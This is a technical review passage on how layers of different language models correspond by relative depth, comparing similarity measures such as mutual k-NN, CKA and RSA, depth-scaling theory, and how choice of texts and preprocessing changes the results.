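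The two fixed pairings did about equally well at predicting smaller models from larger ones. On recall at 1, a retrieval score where 1 is perfect, relative depth reached 0.757 and counting from the end reached 0.759. On a second retrieval score, relative depth did better, at 0.918 against 0.874. The learned mixtures did better than both pairings, with 0.847 on the first score and 0.958 on the second. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, and a trained map can make up for a pairing that is a few layers off, so the small difference between the fixed pairings doesn't mean that layers match equally well under both.

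The learned mixtures also give independent support for a shared order. Sudakov and colleagues did not specify which layers correspond, yet later target layers generally drew on later source layers. Each target layer used a band of neighbouring source layers, and performance fell when the researchers restricted it to one. So it is safer to say that a range of layers in one model corresponds to a range in another than to say that individual layers match.

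### Agreement at every depth

One would expect the first and last layers of different models to be the most alike. The first layers are closest to the text, which the models share, and the last layers are closest to the prediction of the next token, on which good models should often agree. The middle layers are less constrained by either. In a 2020 comparison by Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, lower layers were more similar across models than higher ones.

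Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers matched about as well as early and late ones. For each layer of one model, they took the score of its best match in the other, and this score varied little with depth. If this holds in general, the resemblance between models must extend beyond their inputs and outputs to the intermediate steps, which training doesn't directly control.

Chance agreement is a poor explanation for the diagonal. The chance level of mutual k-NN is the same in every cell of the matrix. Width can inflate CKA, but a model's width rarely changes from layer to layer, so it would raise all the cells of one matrix by roughly the same amount.

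The effective number of dimensions varies between layers, so the chance level of CKA isn't perfectly constant. According to the formula from Shi and colleagues, the chance level for two layers is proportional to a number for the first layer times a number for the second. By chance alone, the layer of model B with the largest number would therefore be the best match for every layer of model A, and the best matches would form a vertical line in the matrix instead of a diagonal.

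An average over the diagonal is more likely to mislead than the positions of the best matches. Suppose two models each have three layers, numbered 1, 3 and 1 in that order, and the chance similarity between two layers is proportional to the product of their numbers. The chance levels on the diagonal are then proportional to 1, 9 and 1, which average 3.7, while the other six cells average 2.3. The diagonal would score higher by chance, even though every layer's best match is the other model's middle layer. Wolfram and Schein avoid this problem by using mutual k-NN, but it matters for studies that look for a diagonal with ordinary CKA.

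### Later comparisons

A full replication would compare every layer of two models with different depths from unrelated families. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) come closest in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They compared Pythia 1.4B, a transformer with 24 layers, with Mamba 1.4B, a state-space model with 48. Like Wolfram and Schein, they used mutual k-NN with k = 10 and cosine distance, but they compared 10,000 individual tokens instead of whole texts. They could do this because the two models split text into the same tokens.

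The overlap was high at corresponding depths, and the neighbours changed considerably from early to late layers in both models. These results support both of Wolfram and Schein's claims with a different text collection and choice of activations. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also report results for a second pair, Falcon 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Pythia had developed the similarity after about 4% of its training.

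A token's nearest neighbours may often be other occurrences of the same word, which two models could easily agree on. That would raise the overall scores, but it wouldn't explain why they depend on depth. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba is also limited. A transformer layer has two parts and a Mamba layer only one, so Pythia's 24 layers and Mamba's 48 contain the same number of parts. Matching layers by relative depth is therefore the same as matching them by the number of parts up to that point. This pair can't show whether layers at similar relative depths would still be the most alike if one model really had twice as many parts.

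Other researchers have found diagonals within one model family, where they are less surprising. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a paper on transferring knowledge between models, compares Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and reports that CKA scores are highest along the main diagonal. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each rarely active. The features match best in a diagonal band. The highest score, 0.73, is between layer 14 of the smaller model (about 54% of the way through) and layer 19 of the larger one (about 45%).

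Results across families are more mixed, especially on whether models agree equally well at every depth. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tested five models from different makers, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They wrote two sets of short texts and used 160 from each for the main comparison. The models' activations agreed more than expected by chance at every depth tested, but agreement was stronger at the final layer (RSA about 0.65) than in the middle of the models (0.33 to 0.45). RSA was even higher before the first layer, at 0.90 or more, but activations there reflect only which words the texts contain. They compared only layers at equal relative depths, so the study can't show whether other pairs of layers would have matched better.

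*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a solo project by a newcomer to the field, measured unbiased CKA between small models for all 81 pairings of nine evenly spaced depths. The average over these pairings was 0.05 to 0.11 between families, compared with 0.61 between two sizes of Llama. The scores between families were still clearly above chance in the shuffling test. They peaked in the late layers and fell sharply in the last few. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best match was between a layer about 70% of the way through one model and a layer a little over 80% of the way through the other.

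*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares two more recent models, Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2. The latter is a language model adapted to turn texts into vectors for search. Mutual k-NN is around 0.5 across many pairs of early and middle layers. This agreement is high, but because it is spread across so many pairs, it gives less support to the idea that each depth has its own distinct arrangement of texts.

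| Comparison | Measure | Where agreement was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Schein, 24 models | Mutual k-NN, last token | About equal at all depths |
| Gabriel and colleagues, five small models | RSA, average over tokens | Final layer, apart from the word vectors before the first layer |
| *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, small models | Unbiased CKA | Late layers, but not the last few |
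| *Semantic Convergence*, two sizes of Gemma 2 | Matched features | Middle layers |
| *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 | Mutual k-NN | High across early and middle layers |

Some of these differences probably come from the methods. Even within *Semantic Convergence*, another analysis gives the highest correlations for early and late layers. The choice of token may also matter. In three of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, the first token had the largest activation in every text. An average over tokens includes that activation, but Wolfram and Schein used last-token activations, which leave it out. Gabriel and colleagues saw no sign that single tokens distorted their averages, so this is only a possible explanation.

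The finding that agreement is equal at every depth is therefore much less secure than the finding that layers match in order. The evidence for a shared order comes from mutual k-NN, CKA within families, matched features and learned maps between models. But most of it concerns models from 2023 and 2024, and the later comparisons across families stop at about 8 billion parameters. For larger models, the main evidence is still Wolfram and Schein's study.

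## Do matching layers sit at exactly the same fraction of depth?

Matching layers sit at only approximately the same relative depth, and the approximation is roughest for models with very different numbers of layers. Between Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and Mistral 7B (32), the early layers match almost one to one, but many middle layers of Llama match just a few of Mistral's, which Wolfram and Schein call layer compression. The late layers all resemble each other, so the diagonal is less distinct there. Wolfram and Schein describe this overall pattern as typical, although the amount of stretching varies between pairs of models.

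The paper suggests a possible explanation but does not test it. Every model, whatever its size, has to parse its input, and this may take about the first 15 to 20 layers. The middle layers may do more abstract work that is partly optional, so a smaller model can fit it into fewer layers.

A literal one-to-one match over the first 15 layers would depart far from equal relative depth. Layer 15 is 47% of the way through Mistral but only 19% of the way through Llama 70B, where equal relative depth would give layer 37 or 38. Mistral's remaining 17 layers would have to cover 65 layers of Llama, almost four each. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfram and Schein's other statement, that the best matches stay close to proportional in every pair. A one-to-one match over 15 to 20 layers fits that statement better when the models have similar depths. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, layer 15 is 47% and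 36% of the way through. The match between Llama 70B and Mistral clearly departs from equal relative depth, but how far is uncertain.

### Predicting a deeper model from a shallower one

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new steps that a shallower model has no room for, or it could spread the same work over more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to tell these apart with two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The 1.5B model has 28 layers and the 14B model has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activation for a token from the smaller model's activation for the same token. Both models split text into the same tokens. They scored each map f by its relative error:

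error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and a map that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. If the larger model used its extra layers for new steps, the activations there should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model, and only about 28 of the 48 layers would be predictable. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations.

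The diagonal is better evidence for stretching than for the absence of new computation. It shows which layer of the smaller model best predicts each layer of the larger one, but even the best prediction can leave a lot out. If the best map for some layer had an error of 0.4, the part it failed to predict could include steps that only the larger model performs. It could also be detail that the smaller model's narrower vectors can't hold, which is unrelated to depth.

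Csordás and colleagues tested only this one pair, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Both models belong to the same family, so a close match is less surprising. The researchers also didn't measure how straight the diagonal is.

### How much of their depth do models use?

Another approach is to find a landmark in each model separately and check whether it lies at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues found a possible landmark near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Before it, most layers partly cancel what is already in the residual stream, so the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream is negative. After it, layers mostly reinforce the stream's contents, and their outputs are much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

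They also skipped single layers while the model processed the earlier part of a text, and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens, but these layers still mattered for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues infer that these layers mainly refine the next-token prediction. If late layers change the activations only slightly, that may be why they all resemble each other in the comparison of Llama and Mistral.

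A model's effective depth is the number of layers before such a transition. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in four sizes of Qwen 2.5. One of their methods finds the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive. Another uses the logit lens, which predicts the next token early by applying the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. This method finds the layer where the difference between the early prediction and the final one has fallen to half its maximum. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems.

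| Model | Layers | Sign change: layer | Sign change: share of depth | Logit lens: layer | Logit lens: share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 0.75 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 0.75 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 32 | 0.69 | 41 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 46 | 0.73 | 58 | 0.92 |

(Hu and colleagues number the layers from 0, so the share is the layer's number plus one, divided by the total.)

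The sign change moves from near layer 20 to layers 32 and 46 in the deeper models, but stays at about 0.7 of the total depth. This supports proportional depth over a fixed number of layers, without relying on any similarity score between models.

However, the landmark is not precise enough to rule out a moderate bend. The two methods place it 7 to 19 percentage points apart. Its location also depends on the text. In the 1.5B model, the sign change comes at 0.61 of the depth on a sentence-completion test and at 0.75 on the mathematics problems. For a reasoning-tuned version of the same model, the logit lens puts the transition at layer 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

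Qwen 3 32B doesn't fit the pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that it uses all its layers, that its early layers matter less than its late ones, and that it starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. It would be a good test of whether relative depth still predicts which layers match when two models use their depth differently.

The share may also change when only depth grows. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports such an experiment with models of 12 to 32 layers, in which the deeper models made poorer use of their layers. In the Qwen family, the deeper models also have more parameters per layer, which may help keep the share constant.

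The difficulty of a problem may also affect which depths match. Hu et al. and Csordás et al. found no sign that pretrained models use more layers for harder problems, but *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that some models do on a relational reasoning task.

### Why theory predicts proportional stretching

There is a mathematical reason to expect proportional stretching between models that differ only in depth. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, much as Euler's method follows a differential equation in small steps. Suppose the ideal activation moves along a continuous path h(s) as s goes from 0 to 1, and f gives its direction and speed at each point. A network with L layers can follow this path in steps of length 1/L:

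h(s + 1/L) ≈ h(s) + f(h(s), s) / L

Layer ℓ then lies near its relative depth, s = ℓ/L. For example, suppose h is a single number that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size. Its exact value halfway along the path is about 1.65. A four-layer network multiplies h by 1.25 at each layer and reaches 1.56 after layer 2. An eight-layer network multiplies h by 1.125 at each layer, reaching 1.27 after layer 2 and 1.60 after layer 4. Layer 2 of the shallower network therefore matches layer 4 of the deeper one.

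In a real network every layer has its own weights, so it isn't obvious that the layers follow a continuous path at all. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that they do under certain conditions. Let each layer have M units, such as neurons or attention heads. If φ is a unit's output and z its weights, each layer computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (1/LM) Σⱼ φ(h_(ℓ−1), z_(j,ℓ))

At the start of training, the weights of all units are independent draws from the same distribution. Each layer's update is therefore a noisy sample of the same average update, and the noise largely cancels over many layers. Neighbouring layers also receive nearly the same inputs and training signals, so their weights keep similar distributions during training.

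Chizat shows that, with high probability, the distance between layer ℓ and the point ℓ/L on the limiting path is at most of the order of

1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term comes from taking finite steps and the second from the random choice of LM units. If a 32-layer network and an 80-layer network both meet the conditions, they stay close to the same path, so layer 16 of the first is close to layer 40 of the second.

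The conditions are strict. The factor 1/(LM) has to shrink each layer's output as the network gets deeper. The units have to be smooth functions, and the residual stream's width and the number of training steps have to stay fixed as depth grows. The networks must also share their training examples and the table that converts inputs into vectors. Chizat found that the predicted error rate fitted well on small networks with ten training examples.

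Some of these conditions can be relaxed. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of limit to transformers trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

Changing the scaling factor has a larger effect. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) analyses networks with random weights in which each layer's update is scaled by 1/√L instead of 1/L. As the networks get deeper, the layer at a given fraction of the depth approaches the state of a random process at a fixed time. Relative depth is still the natural scale, but the randomness no longer cancels out, so two networks with different random weights follow different paths.

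It is also unclear which limit, if any, applies to trained networks. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) measured how trained weights change with depth and found patterns very different from those assumed in the continuous-path theory. Depending on the architecture, the limit could be another differential equation, a random process or neither.

### What language models do

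The theory predicts that each layer of a deeper model changes the activation less. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia models of different depths by measuring the angle between the activations before and after each layer. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as the theory predicts. The first and last layers turned the activation by a large angle in every model.

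However, successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they would be nearly parallel. Liu and colleagues favour another explanation, in which many layers do roughly the same job with different errors, and adding their outputs averages the errors out. The weak relation between neighbouring updates doesn't decide between the two explanations, because in Chizat's theory single layers can also be very noisy while their sum follows a smooth path.

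Liu and colleagues also argue from the training loss, a measure of prediction error. In small test networks, the part of the loss that depends on depth L fell roughly as 1/L³ when the task followed a smooth path and training had converged. It fell as 1/L when the task had no smooth path to follow and the layers averaged their errors. The researchers then fitted about 200 published results for language models and estimated an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the 1 associated with averaging than to 3. They caution that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent.

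Averaging is also compatible with a match by relative depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, and that a deeper model has proportionally more layers in each group. If the first group is the first quarter of every model's layers, it ends at layer 8 in a 32-layer model and layer 20 in an 80-layer model. A match by relative depth therefore doesn't show that the models follow a smooth path.

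Neither explanation accounts for the bend between Llama 70B and Mistral. The fixed first and last layers that Liu and colleagues found are too few to produce it. If the two models' first and last layers match, and Mistral's other 30 layers stretch evenly over Llama's other 78, then layer 8 of Mistral matches layer 19 of Llama, compared with layer 20 under equal relative depth. A one-to-one match over many early layers would require a much longer stage that takes the same number of layers in both models.

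Such a stage may exist because standard transformers don't multiply each layer's output by 1/L. Csordás and colleagues point out that the outputs of all layers have the same expected size at the start of training. Suppose a token's starting vector and every update have equal length and unrelated directions. After eight layers, the starting vector accounts for one ninth of the stream's squared length, whether the model has 32 layers or 80. Early layers would then match by layer number rather than by fraction of depth. Training can change the size of the updates, and some developers use smaller starting weights in deeper models, so this can only be part of an explanation.

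The bend may also have little to do with depth, since Llama 70B and Mistral 7B come from different developers and differ in width and training. Two models could go through the same arrangements of texts in the same order but at different speeds, and nothing in the theory implies that the speeds should agree when the training recipes differ. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, like Mistral 7B, so measuring the bend between it and Llama 3.1 70B would show how much of the bend remains within one family.

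### A design change that moves the match

Matching layers can have different relative depths even when two models have the same number of layers. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) added an n-gram memory to a 24-layer language model with 2 billion parameters. The memory turns activations into discrete symbols, looks up a stored vector for the n-gram formed by the last two or three symbols, and adds the result to the residual stream at layers 2 and 12.

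The purpose is to avoid using the model's layers to recognise fixed phrases. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the activation mainly represents Wales as a region. By layer 4 it represents the title, but it doesn't represent the specific person until layer 6.

They compared the model with a baseline without the memory, trained on the same data. For each layer j of the memory model, they took the baseline layers with the highest CKA and averaged their numbers, weighted by CKA:

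a_j = Σᵢ i × CKAᵢⱼ / Σᵢ CKAᵢⱼ

The shift, a_j − j, was about 2 to 3 for several middle layers, so layer 10 of the memory model, for example, would be most like layers 12 and 13 of the baseline. That is a difference of 8 to 13 percentage points in relative depth. Both models have 24 layers, so matching layers by number, by relative depth or by distance from the end would each predict no shift.

The shift is most meaningful in the middle layers, because near the ends the formula produces a shift by itself. For example, the layers most similar to layer 1 can only be layer 1 or later ones. But the logit lens results are consistent with the CKA results. At most depths from layer 2 onwards, the memory model's early predictions were closer to its final predictions than the baseline's were to its own.

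Zheng and colleagues also trained a 23-layer version of the memory model to see whether the memory could replace a layer. It averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the 24-layer baseline. It did better on three benchmarks and worse on two, one of which was MMLU, a test with four answer options on which both models scored no better than guessing.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between Llama and Mistral, but the models differed in more than the memory. Zheng and colleagues also reduced the number of experts (separate feed-forward networks that the model chooses between for each token) from 16 to 12 to keep the total size about equal. Comparing two baseline models trained from different random starts would show how much of the shift could arise without any change in design.

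## How much does the answer depend on the texts and the measure?

The pattern of matching layers can change with the texts, even when the models and the measure stay the same. Wolfram and Schein's main result comes from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that are mostly news articles. They repeated the comparison on seven other collections: film reviews, opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, MMLU questions, prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, English books, German books and random strings. They report that the diagonal generally appears on other web text too, such as the film reviews, but not on every collection. They ran their statistical test only on OpenWebText, so the evidence for the other collections comes from looking at the matrices.

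### Random strings, translations and instructions

The random strings are the clearest exception. Wolfram and Schein generated 2,048 strings, each made of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. The strings still often had the same nearest neighbours in layers of different models, but there was no diagonal. Early layers of one model resembled both the early and late layers of another, while the middle layers of different models had little in common.

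The agreement comes from the last few characters. If a string ends in "Uc", its nearest neighbours in early and late layers are generally other strings that end in "Uc". But with the 94 characters of a standard keyboard, only about one string in five shares its last two characters with another, so most of the ten neighbours have to be looser matches. Matching the last character alone is still enough to produce a high score. About 22 of the other 2,047 strings share a given string's last character. If each layer's ten neighbours were drawn at random from those 22, two layers would have about 4.5 in common (10 × 10 / 22), which gives a score of 0.45, about 90 times the chance level.

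Wolfram and Schein suggest that middle layers may depend less on superficial features of the text. Random strings contain little else, so the middle layers of different models would have nothing to represent in similar ways.

In another experiment, they gave one model passages from English books and the other model the German translations. The scores were lower than with a single language, but a weak diagonal remained, and middle layers resembled each other more than they resembled early or late ones. Particular characters or endings probably don't explain this, because translation changes them. But the explanation could still be simple, because two passages that share "whale" in English will usually share "Wal" in German, and names, numbers and passage length also survive translation.

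The third experiment compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. The diagonal was strong at all depths on web text, but the late layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. The models and the measure were the same in both runs, so the difference in results must come from the texts.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may carry out the functions that instruction tuning is meant to change, or that the developers may have trained only the late layers. Using the last token may add to the effect, because at the end of an instruction the tuned model is about to begin an answer, while the base model may be about to continue the instruction. There is less reason for the two models to differ at the end of a news article.

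### The last token or an average over all tokens

Many studies, including Wu and Khosla's, average the activations of all the tokens in a text instead of using only the last token's activation. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. The model also uses that activation to predict the next token, so in late layers the activation may depend more on how the text ends than on what the text is about.

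Averaging activations over a text's tokens emphasises what the tokens have in common. Suppose each token's activation is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all tokens in the text and has a squared length of 1, and an individual part with a squared length of 9. The shared part then makes up 10% of a single token's squared length. If the individual parts are unrelated, averaging over 100 tokens reduces their contribution to 9/100 = 0.09, so the shared part makes up 1/1.09, or 92%, of the average's squared length.

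The shared part could be the text's topic, language or general vocabulary. If these change little from layer to layer, averages will look alike at many depths and blur the diagonal. But averages are less sensitive to how a text ends. The last two characters make up only 2% of each random string, so the match between early and late layers would probably be much weaker with averages.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found a diagonal when they compared individual tokens, so it doesn't depend on using the ends of texts. It is less certain that the diagonal remains when activations are averaged. Wolfram and Schein used only last tokens and Wu and Khosla used only averages, so we can't measure the effect of this choice from either study.

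### Close neighbours and overall geometry

Wu and Khosla's 16 models differ from Wolfram and Schein's in other ways too. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which read a sentence in both directions at once, and two are versions of GPT-2. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 combine an encoder with a model that reads from left to right. The texts are single sentences, 10,000 from each of two web collections.

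The models' RSA score is about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 over close pairs. The close-pair score rises steadily as the neighbourhoods grow, reaching about 0.31 when each neighbourhood covers the nearest 20% of sentences.

Wu and Khosla designed their method to put local and overall agreement on a common scale, but the two scores don't have the same null baseline. They count a pair of sentences as close if either sentence is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. Suppose the two models' distances are unrelated, and rank them from 0 (closest) to 1 (furthest). About half of the selected pairs then have a rank near 0 in the first model and any rank in the second. The other half have a rank near 0 in the second model and any rank in the first. A small distance in one model therefore tends to go with a larger one in the other:

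- average rank in each model = 1/4
- variance in each model = 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48
- covariance = 0 − 1/16 = −3/48
- correlation = −3/5 = −0.6

This calculation assumes that every sentence is about the same distance from its neighbours, which is not quite true of real activations. But it shows that unrelated models could have a strongly negative local score, while their overall score would be about 0. A local score of 0.10 is therefore further above chance than an overall score of 0.10.

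Wu and Khosla also used a second version that avoids this problem. It includes every pair, with a weight that shrinks as the distances d_A and d_B in the two models grow:

weight = √(exp(−d_A/τ) × exp(−d_B/τ))

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on close pairs. The weight is a product of one factor for each model, so unrelated distances stay unrelated after weighting, and the baseline is 0. This version also gave lower scores for close pairs. Models therefore seem to match less well on close pairs than on the overall arrangement, though comparing 0.10 with 0.53 probably exaggerates the gap.

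This result is compatible with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that agreement on neighbours grows with model capability, while calibrated measures of overall geometry mostly show no such trend. Wu and Khosla point out that they compared local with overall agreement within the same pairs of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues examined how agreement changes from weaker to stronger models. For example, if local agreement were 0.02 for small models and 0.10 for large ones, and overall agreement were 0.53 for both, only local agreement would have grown, but overall agreement would still be more than five times as high in the large models.

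The two studies also define local agreement differently. Wu and Khosla's score depends on the distances between neighbouring sentences, so it can be low even if each sentence has the same neighbours in both models. Gröger and colleagues found that vision and language models share neighbours but not exact distances, so the two studies support each other on this point.

### Agreement at different depths

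Wu and Khosla measured local agreement only at the second-to-last layer, but in an appendix they repeated most of their other tests at equal relative depths throughout the models. They used RSA and two measures that first fit a map between the models' activations. One fits a Procrustes map, and the other fits any linear map, including those that stretch the activations.

For a varied sample of sentences, agreement measured by RSA generally fell with depth, while agreement under the two fitted maps rose through the middle layers. The models, sentences and averages were the same, so whether early or middle layers agree more can depend on the measure alone. This may explain some of the conflicting results in earlier studies. The appendix compares only layers at equal relative depth, so it doesn't test for a diagonal.

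The texts also affect where agreement is highest. On sentences from a neuroscience study, agreement peaked in the middle of the models, not in the earliest layers.

Wu and Khosla also tested whether agreement depends on obvious differences between sentences. They had a language model write groups of 50 sentences, where the sentences in each group share one property. They then computed RSA within each group at the second-to-last layer.

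| What the sentences in a group share | RSA |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (comparison set) | 0.48 |
| The underlying task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning, in different words | 0.50 |
| The surrounding context | 0.46 |
| The relation they describe, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form, with different words and meaning | 0.33 |

Most of these restrictions made little difference, but groups of sentences with the same grammatical form gave the lowest agreement at every depth and with all three measures. Some of the usual agreement may therefore come from differences in form, which these groups remove. Vocabulary may also matter, because Wu and Khosla did not let sentences in these groups reuse content words from the sentence each group was built on.

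To find out which properties of sentences the models represent similarly, the researchers measured distances between the original sentences in the first model and distances from each original sentence to altered versions of the others in the second. Paraphrasing lowered RSA only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44. Putting the words in random order lowered it to 0.22.

Word order matters more in deeper layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as the originals matched themselves, and better than paraphrases did. Within the early layers, paraphrases became a better match than scrambled sentences. The earliest agreement seems to depend mostly on which words a sentence contains, and later agreement more on how those words fit together.

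Agreement hardly changed when the people in a sentence swapped roles, as when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president". Averaging over tokens may partly explain this. Both sentences contain the same words, so the averages of their word vectors are practically identical before the first layer. Differences can only develop as attention moves information between tokens, and the average may hide many of them. RSA also measures each sentence's distance from hundreds of unrelated ones, and a small shift in one sentence's activation barely changes the order of those distances.

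Negation had a much larger effect. Alterations such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. These alterations also change the words, but their effect was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the models. Wu and Khosla take this as a sign that different words do not fully explain the drop.

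Natural sentences gave the highest agreement. RSA fell to 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words, but it was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words. Like the results for random strings, this shows that two models can agree without representing any meaning.

### Blocks of layers inside one model

A diagonal could also hide a coarser structure, in which several neighbouring layers have similar arrangements before a more abrupt change. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) found signs of this within single models. They compared how layers arrange the tokens of one text, rather than how layers arrange different texts.

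In each layer, they linked every token after the first to the earlier token with the nearest activation. These links form a tree. To compare two layers, they counted the links that appear in only one of their trees. In a text of five tokens, for instance, each tree has four links. If the trees share three links, each has one that the other lacks, so the difference is 2.

The layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B formed blocks, which Sakajo and colleagues call islands. Layers have more similar trees within a block than between blocks. When they sorted the layers into three or four groups, the results were consistent across texts for all but one of their measures. They report that they found the same kind of blocks with mutual k-NN, so the pattern doesn't depend on comparing tokens within a text.

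In a 32-layer model, three or four equal blocks would have 8 to 11 layers each. If another model had corresponding blocks, the high scores in the affinity matrix would look more like a staircase than a smooth line. But Sakajo and colleagues compared layers only within each model, so it is still unknown whether the blocks of different models correspond.

They also measured how often connected parts of the tree covered an unbroken stretch of text, such as tokens 5 to 8, and how this changed with depth in each model separately. It became more common up to about the middle of both models and less common after that. When they shuffled the input tokens, it became less common overall, so it depends on the natural order of the text. The shared turning point near the middle fits a match by relative depth, but the models have 32 and 28 layers, which is too close to rule out a match by layer number.

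Their experiment with removing layers shows how much the measure can matter in practice. They scored each layer by how similar its activations were to those of the layer before, then removed the layers that seemed to change them the least. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they removed layers 24 to 27 when they used cosine similarity, and layers 24, 25, 26 and 31 when they used CKA. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% for the full model to 43.0% with cosine similarity and 5.8% with CKA.

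For Qwen 2.5 7B, cosine similarity selected layers 15 to 17, while CKA selected layers 4, 25 and 27. This time CKA's layers scored higher on MMLU (70.0% against 56.1%) but lower on the mathematics problems (26.3% against 35.9%). The researchers used the same Wikipedia texts for both measures, so the difference in selected layers must come from the measure.

### Directions between inputs

The result that fits the diagonal least well comes from Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They compared 19 language models and 25 vision models by the directions between inputs. If aᵢ and aⱼ are one model's activations for two inputs, and bᵢ and bⱼ are the other model's, the score is

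cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

It is 1 if the step from input j to input i has the same direction in both models. Shang and colleagues first prepare the activations so that their directions are comparable:

1. Keep only the 500 directions in which each model's activations vary most.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all 500 directions, which is called whitening.
3. Fit a Procrustes map between the models on 10,000 inputs, and compute the score on others.

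Pairs of language models scored 0.73 on average, while models with random weights scored about 0. Using 100 directions instead of 500 raised the average for language models to 0.84.

Comparing the activations of single inputs, cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), gave only 0.36. Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the positions of the inputs. However, they add each model's average activation back before computing the scores, and this average cancels out of aᵢ − aⱼ but not out of aᵢ. Without it, the two scores should be about equal, because products that involve two different inputs tend to average out. So the gap between 0.73 and 0.36 probably comes more from differences in the models' average activations than from models sharing directions more than positions.

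The choice of measure can also affect how large a change appears. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model to classify images, agreement with the original model fell from 1.0 to 0.72 for directions in the deep layers, but changed by less than 0.05 for single inputs.

Shang and colleagues also computed the direction score for every pair of layers in two models. For pairs of vision models, the high scores lay along the diagonal of the resulting matrix, where the layers are at similar relative depths. Pairs of language models had high scores across much of the matrix, especially among the middle and deep layers. They suggest that vision models build up meaning gradually from simple visual features, while language models carry meaning from the first word vectors onwards. But their comparison of language models differs from Wolfram and Schein's in almost every respect.

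| | Wolfram and Schein | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Web pages, mostly news | Captions of photographs |
| Activation | Last token | Average over tokens |
| Preparation | None | 500 directions, whitening, Procrustes map |
| Score | Shared nearest neighbours | Agreement of directions between texts |
| Pattern for language models | Diagonal | Broad similarity, especially in middle and deep layers |

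Each of these choices could make a diagonal less distinct. Captions are short, and their words may largely determine their meaning, which would leave later layers with less to add. Averaging strengthens whatever a caption's words have in common at every depth.

Whitening could have an even more direct effect. Suppose every layer represents a text's topic and its ending. In layer 10, the activations vary ten times as much with the ending as with the topic, and in layer 30 the reverse is true. A text's nearest neighbours will mostly have similar endings in layer 10 and similar topics in layer 30, so mutual k-NN between the two layers will be low. Whitening makes both properties count equally in both layers, so the texts are then arranged identically in the two layers.

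If language models behave like this, both studies could be right. The layers would contain much the same information, but the properties that dominate the distances would change with depth similarly across models. Neither study tests this. Whitening doesn't remove every diagonal, since vision models still had one after the same preparation. Mutual k-NN doesn't always produce a narrow diagonal either, since the agreement between Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 was broad.

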